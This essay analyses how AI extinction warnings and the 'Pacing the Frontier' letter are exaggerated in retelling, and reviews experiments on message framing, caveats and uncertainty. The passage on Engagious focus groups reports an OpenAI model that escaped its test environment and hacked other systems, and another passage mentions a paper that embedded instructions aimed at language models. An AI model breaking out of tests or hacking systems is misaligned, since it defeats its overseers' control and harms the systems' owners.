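The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists opponents' charges against the proposal, which include regulatory capture (companies shaping rules to suit themselves), virtue signalling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop by itself. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complains that many opponents ignored the distinction between preparing for a slowdown and starting one, and that some warned of "international tyranny". He supports the letter and mostly describes these opponents without quoting them, so his account is weak evidence of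 how common the misreading was.

Some of the charges don't depend on a misreading. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September David Sacks told the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, to discipline AI companies. By then the debate had moved on from the July letter, but the objection that companies can slow down without the government's help also applies to the letter.

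People who wanted a slowdown overstated the letter's request too. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of three AI companies demanding that they pause development. He told them their own scientists had called for "a pause button" and quoted the letter's warning about losing control. "Button" fairly describes a tool that nobody has used yet, but Sanders used the letter to support an immediate pause, which its signatories had not requested.

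Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed, gave the clearest reply. He wrote that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A slowdown could still be that fast because they expect automated research to make progress explode. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, in which a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that takes the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. An opponent who takes "slowdown" to mean that AI would progress more slowly than it did last year has misunderstood what Ball wants.

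But Ball's two conditions aren't in the letter, which sets no time limit or target speed, so opponents couldn't have dropped them. Ball also doesn't speak for everyone who signed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". In late November, by contrast, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

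The letter could attract all of them because it was vague. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate, and defends one phrase about "emerging risks" as "maximally ambiguous on purpose", because plainer language would have lost signatures. Soares was glad of the letter on the whole, but called "pace" a weasel word. The signatories are right to object when people say they demanded an immediate slowdown, but because the letter was vague, they have less reason to complain when people guess wrongly how long or how strict a future slowdown would be.

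### Do the losses favour one side?

All five claims became stronger or simpler in retelling, but they didn't all lose the same kind of condition.

| Warning | Common retelling | What went missing | Is the author's reply fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction | Disempowerment, the other questions, and the people who didn't reply | Mostly |
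| *TIME* essay | He wants to bomb data centres, or prefers nuclear war | The international agreement, and the difference between a risk of war and a war | On nuclear first use, yes; on bombing, no |
| *AI 2027* | AI doom is due in 2027, and then a few years later | The second ending and the range of dates | Partly, because the authors chose the title |
| Soares's savings | He is certain that everyone will die | "More than 50%", and the chance to prevent it | Yes, on certainty |
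| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI staff want the government to slow AI down now | "May need the option" | Yes on "now", less so on how long and how much |

In retellings, Soares's probability became a certainty, the *AI 2027* scenario became a forecast, and policies that the *TIME* essay and the open letter proposed for particular circumstances became demands. The best-known retelling of the survey kept the 10 per cent figure but left out what it referred to and who had supplied it.

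It is harder to say who gained. Harris and Tegmark want people to take the danger seriously, and their version of the survey made the danger sound worse. Yudkowsky and Soares were made to look more extreme than they are, which suits people who want to dismiss them. Wilkins calls Soares a "prolific doom-monger". *AI 2027* probably helped first one side and then the other, since a firm date makes a warning more urgent but makes the forecasters look foolish once the date moves. Opponents and Sanders skewed the open letter in the same direction, for opposite reasons.

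An exaggeration can also help the other side. Harris's sentence gave Techdirt an error to expose, and a reader who learns that the claim is "false" may not find out that nearly half the respondents did give such an answer.

Five cases couldn't settle the question even if all of them had been distorted in the same direction. These five are famous partly because somebody objected to them. Faithful retellings, such as TechSpot's story or the treaty proposal's footnoted 38 per cent, don't provoke rebuttals and are easy to overlook. All five are also warnings, so they are no evidence of how often people exaggerate claims that AI is safe or will soon cure most diseases. And with only five cases, if each distortion were equally likely to help either side, at least four would still help the same side 37.5 per cent of the time. To find out, researchers would have to pick claims from both sides before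 looking at the coverage, then compare each claim with a random sample of its retellings.

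## Does framing change what readers believe?

Reading about the dangers of AI makes people more worried about them, at least when researchers ask within a few minutes. It has less effect on whether people want action, and messages about extinction are less effective at making them want it than messages about jobs or children.

Researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Awareness means knowing the claim that AI could end humanity, or thinking of it without prompting. Belief means finding it likely. Support for action means wanting governments or companies to act, or being willing to act oneself. People can hold the belief without making it a priority, as with the American voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's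 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. By a wide margin, their most common reason was that other problems matter more, which people can think without dismissing the danger.

### Before and after a news story

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, has tested the effect of real news coverage. In its first study, from December 2022, 500 American and Dutch adults each read one article or watched one video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning. Before and after, they listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would.

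According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, 40 per cent of participants became more aware of the risk, though this ranged from 26 to 64 per cent depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

The awareness figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked again for causes of extinction. The score also counts everyone who added AI to the list or moved it up, without subtracting those who moved it down, so random changes of mind alone would produce a positive score. The average estimate avoids the second problem, but participants could still guess what the researchers hoped to see, and no comparison group watched something unrelated.

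In a second study, in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven new items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay, which contains the airstrike sentence, raised the average extinction estimate most, by 11 percentage points. Another *TIME* essay and a Fox News article raised it by about 4. Increases in concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 0.7 points for a Fox News video to 1.5 for items from CNN and *The Economist*.

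The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. That may be true, but the outlets also ran different stories, and trust in *TIME* can't explain the gap between the two *TIME* essays. The groups were also so small that the difference in awareness between *The Economist* (52 per cent) and CNN (48 per cent) amounted to two people.

A more useful result comes from the answers people gave before they saw anything. In December 2022, 6.9 per cent listed AI as a possible cause of extinction. By April 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT, 12.3 per cent did. (That is a rise of 78 per cent. The Observatory's post gives it as 178.)

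A public talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a similar effect. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9. Attendees chose from seven bands, so the median could only move in jumps, and 61 per cent chose the same band both times.

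Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. These groups are small, and Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, but it makes sense that an argument has the most effect on people hearing it for the first time. If so, slogans may also have the most effect on newcomers, who are least able to tell what a slogan leaves out.

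### Mock articles and single sentences

A control group helps separate the effect of a message from the effect of answering the same question twice. An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 included one. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 American adults from an online panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, another read a 405-word article on its risks, and the control group read nothing more.

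Both articles covered the same topics, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. In the hopeful article, AI gives every pupil personal teaching, while in the other, students may never learn to write properly and may spend more time with devices than with teachers. The table shows how far each article shifted readers relative to the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
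|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation important? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

(The second and third rows are identical in the text of the article, which may be a copying error.)

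The article on risks had two to three times the effect of the article on benefits. Only the article on risks changed how much regulation people wanted, and that change was about a quarter the size of its effect on beliefs about AI's impact.

The control group may not be comparable to the two groups that read articles. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so the remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids this problem, and the gap between them is large, at 1.2 points on the first question.

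The article on risks was mostly about everyday harms, so it is little guide to how readers respond to warnings of extinction. *“Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI”* reports an older experiment that tested this more directly. Some Americans read a sentence about dangers that "could spell the end of humanity", and others read one about AI improving lives. Support for developing AI was slightly higher after the hopeful sentence (59 per cent) than after the frightening one (55 per cent), and was 58 per cent among people who read neither.

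Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves, but they did change the effect of the sentences. A Terminator at the top of an article may therefore reduce support for AI less than critics of such pictures expect. The experiment did not test whether the picture makes readers take the argument less seriously.

Messages that combine hope and fear are less common in these experiments. In a 2018 thesis, Obozintsev found that combining the two gave people stronger positive feelings about AI but had no other clear effect on their opinions.

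### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines, with a few opening lines, about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

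The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. In February, ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

The best evidence for distraction comes from May, when people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass the threshold by chance if the headlines had no effect.

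The June experiment found a rise of 0.11 rather than another fall. The reported *p*-value implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in May is unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The paper's title is therefore a little too definite. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

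Oddly, participants rated the impact of the catastrophic outcomes about as high as that of the present harms. Anyone who seriously pictured the end of humanity would presumably rate its impact higher than that of biased software, so some participants may not have pictured it at all.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying more about extinction makes readers worry less about bias and job losses. But critics also argue that extinction takes money, newspaper space and legislators' time away from these problems. Legislators may have to choose which problem to spend time on, even if readers can worry about both. Testing this second claim would require data on budgets and agendas rather than ratings from people who have just read five headlines.

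### Which messages make people want to act?

People can believe that AI is dangerous without knowing what to do about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

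Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

In a forced choice, some messages must rank below others even if they all work. The result therefore shows only that people found the other messages more compelling, not that extinction messages fail to move people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental health average, and a weak message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

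A British trial makes unlucky wording a less likely explanation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms and then said how willing they were to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The post adds that the largest protest so far by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people in London. This is weaker evidence because turnout also depends on how well a group organises.

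Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers concede they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. Their focus groups also found that people who care about jobs rarely connect the subject to politics and often see retraining as their own responsibility, so even the theme that did best may not get many people to a protest.

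An account of a real event may move people whom warnings don't. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans, who used dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.

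Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figure. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The result still makes sense, because the incident has already happened, while a chief executive's warning depends on trust in the speaker, and some listeners suspect marketing.

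In the July round, participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. If this holds outside focus groups, campaigners don't need to persuade everyone that AI could end humanity before asking for safety rules.

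Belief probably still affects how strongly people hold such views. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented policies. People picked policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. That link is a correlation, since the survey didn't vary how risky AI appeared. People who already like caution may both see more risk and prefer safer policies.

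The table sorts the main results by outcome.

| What people read or heard | Awareness | Belief | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items on extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | Up | Up | No rise in support for military involvement in AI |
| The Harvard talk | No data | Up, mostly among newcomers | Agreement that the risk is a global priority went from 93% to 96% |
| Catastrophic headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | No data | Up slightly | Not among the main results |
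| Mock article on everyday risks | No data | Clearly more negative about AI | Slightly more support for regulation |
| Competing short messages (Trippenbach and colleagues) | No data | No data | Jobs highest, extinction lowest |
| The OpenAI incident (Engagious) | New to most people | Catastrophe seemed more plausible | Already present before the story |

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children, then use the public pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Independent audits and safety tests before release could serve both purposes. But they admit that such a campaign may win only age limits for chatbots. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence has more reason to doubt the strategy than someone who wants audits, because it is hard to ask for a ban without explaining what it would prevent.

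### After the survey ends

These experiments mostly measure people's views right after one exposure. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of the effect persisted. If that were true here, the 6.8-point rise in the average extinction estimate would shrink to about 3.4 points. The Observatory did not follow up with participants to check.

Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side. In YouGov's test of the six-month pause, support changed by only a few points whether people saw no arguments, the supporters' case or both sides. That is much less than the mock articles would suggest, perhaps because the descriptions were short or because people found the pause easy to judge without help.

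The samples may also differ from the public. A commenter under the Existential Risk Observatory's summary warned that people on Prolific, the survey platform the Observatory used, are quite liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent of them preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi used Prolific too, but balanced their samples by ideology and gender. Most of the experiments predate the incidents of 2026. People who have since heard about AI agents breaking out of tests may react less to a warning because it is no longer news, or more because they now find it credible.

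Several of the researchers want the public to worry more or to demand regulation. That doesn't make their results wrong, and Trippenbach and colleagues published a result that many people who worry about extinction won't like. But the researchers' aims are a reason to give more weight to experiments with control groups and preregistered hypotheses.

### Roulette or surgery?

Bostrom prefers risky surgery to Russian roulette as an analogy, and either one gives readers something to compare the danger with before they see any numbers.

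| | Russian roulette | Risky surgery | Launching superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody goes ahead? | The player stays healthy | The patient soon dies | People now alive die over the coming decades, but humanity may continue |
| Who bears the risk? | The player | The patient | Everyone, including children |
| Who has agreed to it? | The player | The patient, after medical advice | Nobody has asked most people |
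| Where do the odds come from? | One bullet and six chambers | Records of earlier operations | Guesses, because nobody has done it before |
| Does waiting improve the odds? | No | Sometimes, though the patient may get worse | Yes, if safety research succeeds |
| What does success bring? | Survival, and perhaps a prize | Recovery | Possibly much longer and better lives |

The surgery analogy assumes that the patient will die without the operation, which fits people now alive but not the species. Both the surgery and Russian roulette analogies are too kind to the people who would launch the system, because they would risk everyone's lives without consent, not just their own. Critics who speak of roulette often mean that companies are holding the gun to other people's heads, but players of Russian roulette aim at themselves, so readers have to work out the intended meaning. A surgeon who operates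 on a whole town without asking would be closer to what Häggström objects to.

The surgery analogy also encourages trust, because readers picture a trained surgeon, a hospital with rules and a known survival rate, none of which exists for superintelligence. The roulette analogy suggests pure recklessness, so it doesn't fit a developer who takes precautions.

Russian roulette is a poor analogy for people who want a pause for safety research, because spinning the cylinder next year is exactly as dangerous as spinning it today. In Bostrom's analogy, a patient may sensibly wait for a better technique. This leaves room for the delays in his own models, and a reader who takes the analogy as an argument for going ahead at once has missed part of it.

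Research on other subjects gives some reason to think that the choice of analogy matters. In one experiment, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime in a city as either a beast or a virus. People were more likely to suggest policing and punishment if they read that crime was a beast, and social reform if they read that it was a virus. But Gerard Steen and colleagues later did not find the effect in a series of follow-up experiments. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on framing in language. They call framing powerful but say its effects "are not inevitable", since people can reframe an issue for themselves.

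The evidence on gains and losses is firmer. In a classic 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave better odds of living five years, but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after it. When the figures described how many people survived, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent when the same outcomes were described as deaths. The wording swayed doctors as easily as patients. An AI launch may therefore attract more support if it is described as having "an 80 per cent chance of survival" rather than "a 20 per cent chance of extinction", even without an analogy.

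No published experiment seems to have compared the roulette and surgery analogies for AI. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of other analogies for AI, including an amplifier, steroids and a rigged game, but these were about bias, not extinction. A direct test would be simple. Researchers could describe the same risk and benefits to everyone, add the roulette analogy for one group, the surgery analogy for another and no analogy for a third, then ask whether to launch, wait or never launch. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

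Researchers should also ask whether participants believe that AI would improve health and lengthen lives. When Engagious played its groups a script in favour of rapid AI progress, they didn't believe many of its claims about these benefits. Someone who doubts that an operation works has little reason to accept its risks, however well the analogy describes them.

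## Can authors keep their conditions attached?

Authors can keep their conditions attached to some extent. If they write a condition into their main claim, there is a fair chance it will be repeated, but most news stories leave out a separate caveat. Adding a caveat seems to have few drawbacks, so authors rarely have a good reason not to. Nearly all the evidence comes from health news. For AI there are mostly individual cases, in which authors tried a one-sentence statement, a conditional title, a list of instructions to reporters or a public correction.

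### A trial of caveats

The best test is a randomised trial by Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases on health research shortly before issuing them, and the researchers chose at random which edits to suggest for each. For some releases, they suggested matching the claims to the evidence, for example by writing that wine "may increase" cancer risk if the study had found only a correlation. For others, they suggested adding an explicit caveat, such as that an observational study can't show that wine caused the cancer. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got a harmless change of word, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press officers could refuse the suggestions. The researchers then checked 2,257 news stories.

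When the researchers had suggested a statement about cause and effect for the press release, 15 per cent of stories contained one, compared with 10 per cent when they hadn't. That difference could be due to chance. But the two groups of releases also differed less than planned, because press officers rejected about four in ten of the suggested statements and had started adding their own. Such a statement appeared in 40 per cent of the releases for which the researchers had suggested one, and in 17 per cent of the others.

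Comparing releases as the press offices actually issued them gives much larger gaps. These are the percentages for observational studies:

| What the news story contained | When the release had it | When the release didn't |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious headline | 56 | 23 |
| A cautious main claim | 64 | 34 |
| An explicit caveat about cause and effect | 20 | 1 |

This comparison wasn't randomised, so careful press offices may attract careful reporters. But it fits the randomised result. If a fifth of stories repeat a caveat from the release and almost none add one that the release lacks, a 23-point gap between the releases should produce a gap of about 5 points in the news, which is what the trial found.

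So about four in five stories dropped a caveat that was in the press release. Cautious wording in the main claim carried over more often, but the release wasn't responsible for all of that caution, since a third of stories were cautious even when the release wasn't. Doing both may help most with headlines, which matched the evidence in 62 per cent of stories when the researchers had suggested both changes and in 49 to 52 per cent in the other three groups. However, the trial was too small to test combinations properly.

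### What a caveat costs

Press offices that added caveats didn't lose coverage. In the trial, 53 per cent of the releases for which the researchers had suggested a statement made the news, compared with 56 per cent of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) had also found no loss of coverage across 996 earlier releases, though a Dutch study found a small loss.

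Readers don't seem to mind caveats. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) showed people short news stories, including one reporting that testosterone reduced empathy. Some versions ended with a sentence saying more research was needed, and others also explained why. On a scale from 0 to 100, the versions with only the sentence lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by 14 points, and the versions with an explanation lowered them by 19. Readers' interest changed by less than half a point.

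Another experiment used caveats that had no bearing on the conclusion. The testosterone story now ended with a remark about activity in a part of the brain, introduced as "One caveat to the findings". Readers still rated the researchers about 6 points less confident. The same remark had no such effect when it began "In an exciting development".

That is encouraging for anyone who fears that a caveat is too technical, but it also shows that readers can notice that a scientist is being careful without knowing what about. A reader who comes away thinking that Bostrom sounds cautious, for example, still doesn't know that he left out future generations.

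Bott and colleagues also put 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom and asked which of a set of press releases deserved a story. Caveats made no detectable difference to their choices. Only 17 of the 323 reasons the students gave for their decisions on releases with caveats related to the caveat. Experienced editors might be more put off by caveats than the students were.

Social media is the one place where cautious messages measurably spread less. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used software to score the uncertainty of more than two million tweets about research. When a person's tweet was one standard deviation more uncertain than usual for them, it got about 4 per cent fewer retweets. In a follow-up experiment, 292 participants were also somewhat less willing to share uncertain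 messages.

The experiment probably overstates the disadvantage of honest wording. ChatGPT wrote both versions of each message, and one "certain" version said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids, where the original tweet had said "may increase". The experiment therefore compared hype with hedging and didn't test a plain version. Conditions also differ from hedges, because an author can write "if we count only people now alive" and then state the result with complete confidence. Neither study tested a sentence like that.

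### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Stating uncertainty usually lowers readers' trust only a little, but the wording matters. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The range had no effect on trust in the people who wrote the report. The vague sentence lowered that trust slightly, but not when the researchers repeated the test.

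*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result for ranges, using COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 experiments, 23 of which had individually found no effect. Most of those experiments used invented communicators, so the results may not apply well to a famous philosopher or the head of an AI company.

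An average effect of zero can also hide differences between audiences. According to *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025), people's reactions depend on whether the evidence fits what they already believe. The kind of uncertainty matters too. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge made a message very slightly more credible, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect. This is a problem for people who write about AI, because experts disagree about it and an honest account has to say so.

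Admitting uncertainty early may limit the loss of trust if a claim later has to be revised. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes research by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than a government representative had told them. Trust in the representative fell less among people whose first message had admitted uncertainty. Forecasters who may have to move a date, as happened with *AI 2027*, have the same reason to publish a range at the start.

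### One sentence, two ways

Bostrom opened his LessWrong post with a warning about what the paper leaves out. But people who retell a paper mostly copy or paraphrase single sentences, and even someone who quotes a full sentence from the abstract omits the warning.

His abstract opens by comparing the development of superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". There are two easy ways to add the missing condition:

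- *Caveat beside the claim:* "Developing superintelligence is like having risky surgery for a fatal illness. This paper considers only people now alive."
- *Condition inside the claim:* "People now alive, unlike humanity as a whole, are like a patient who will die without risky surgery."

A reporter can accurately quote the first sentence of the first version and lose the condition. In the second version, "people now alive" is the subject, so a reporter would have to rewrite the sentence to remove it. A reporter could still cut "unlike humanity as a whole", but that would weaken the contrast and keep the limit. The second version is also less dramatic, and some people who shared the first wouldn't share it.

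The health trial supports the second version, though only by analogy, because "may" is one word and Bostrom's condition takes several. Bott and colleagues add that a qualification inside the claim can shape a reader's first impression, while a later caveat has to correct that impression. They found no sign that their own caveats were less effective for coming later, but their readers answered questions straight after reading.

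Readers can misunderstand a condition even when it is in the same sentence as the claim. In his simplest model, Bostrom writes that developing superintelligence "increases our remaining life expectancy provided that" the risk of annihilation is below 97 per cent. People repeated the number, but some took it as the level of risk he finds acceptable. The more important condition, about whose lives count, depends on the word "our", which hardly anyone would notice.

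### Twenty-two words

Authors can also write a slogan with almost no conditions to lose. In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

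In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained why the statement was short. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, and he thought a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". He also wanted to show how many such experts there were. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

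Leaving out detail was sensible for that purpose, because every extra detail would have reduced the number of signatures. MIRI quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 per cent within 20 years, and on another occasion as putting the existential threat above 50 per cent. He could have signed the statement while holding either view.

It also means readers can infer little from the signatures about what anyone should do. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signatories hadn't explained what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who was responsible for doing so. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* reports sceptics' view that talk of distant dangers could help companies head off rules about nearer ones. The center mentioned the harm AI was already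 causing in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, but far fewer people would have read that than the sentence itself.

Even a text this short changed in retelling. The signatories listed AI as a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, without ranking the three. Roose wrote that they wanted AI considered a risk "on a par with" the other two, and The Spokesman-Review's headline read "on par with nukes". Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times as likely as extinction from AI could agree with the original but not with either retelling.

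### The title that kept its "if"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like the similar line in MIRI's *The Problem*, the title omits the qualification about present methods. The title is also less hedged than *The Problem*, which calls extinction the "expected outcome".

The authors say they mean the title literally. In the introduction, they restate it with the conditions about present techniques and present understanding, and insist that they are not exaggerating for effect. That answers people who suspect them of hype, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the cover and concludes that superintelligence could never be safe, which the authors don't claim. Still, leaving the conditions out of the title makes little difference to a decision about the next few years if methods stay roughly as they are.

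The *Guardian*'s sympathetic review kept the condition in its headline by printing the book's full title before its own summary, "how AI could kill us all". *New Scientist* dropped the condition in its headline, "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". The magazine was denying a forecast the authors hadn't made, since they want a worldwide ban and think one would prevent the deaths.

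Bostrom, an expert on the subject, also changed the condition. He writes in his paper that Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that everyone dies if anyone builds *AGI*. The "it" in their book's title is easy to misread. It refers to superintelligence, and a system that can match people at most intellectual work might fall well short of that. Bostrom says that he isn't drawing a precise line between the two terms, which is fine for his own models but broadens the book's claim.

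### Long versions, short versions and banned words

If a paper is going to circulate in a short version anyway, its authors can write that version themselves, as MIRI does. *The Problem*, its long statement, has an estimated reading time of 39 minutes and opens with a box directing readers to a shorter document, *The Briefing*. Near the top, *The Problem* also states its main claim in bold and includes the condition about present methods in the same sentence. A list of five key points comes directly below, the last of which is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

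This is good practice, and reporters who visit the site have little excuse for getting MIRI's position wrong. But it doesn't help people who never visit, and they are much more likely to have heard the book's title.

In June 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab released *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study in which they recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. In an FAQ on the project's website, they asked people, and journalists in particular, not to say that the study showed AI making us "dumb" or causing "brain rot" or "harm", because the paper doesn't use those words. They also put instructions in the paper telling language models to read only a particular table.

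The request was reasonable, since a small study of essay writing can't show lasting damage. But the paper's title and subtitle made the request harder to follow. The title recalls "This is your brain on drugs", an American anti-drug advertisement from the 1980s, and the subtitle mentions "cognitive debt". A reporter could fairly ask why "debt" is acceptable and "harm" isn't. A list of banned words also doesn't give a reporter anything to write instead. One approved sentence that included the number of participants and the task would probably have been more useful.

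### Sounding like science fiction

Some authors worry less about losing a condition than about readers dismissing the whole subject. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains his restrained tone in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay on what AI could do for the world if all goes well. He dislikes how public figures talk about the world after AGI like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and thinks it dangerous to describe practical goals in religious terms. He also avoids "sci-fi" baggage, such as uploaded minds and space exploration, because he thinks that tone makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

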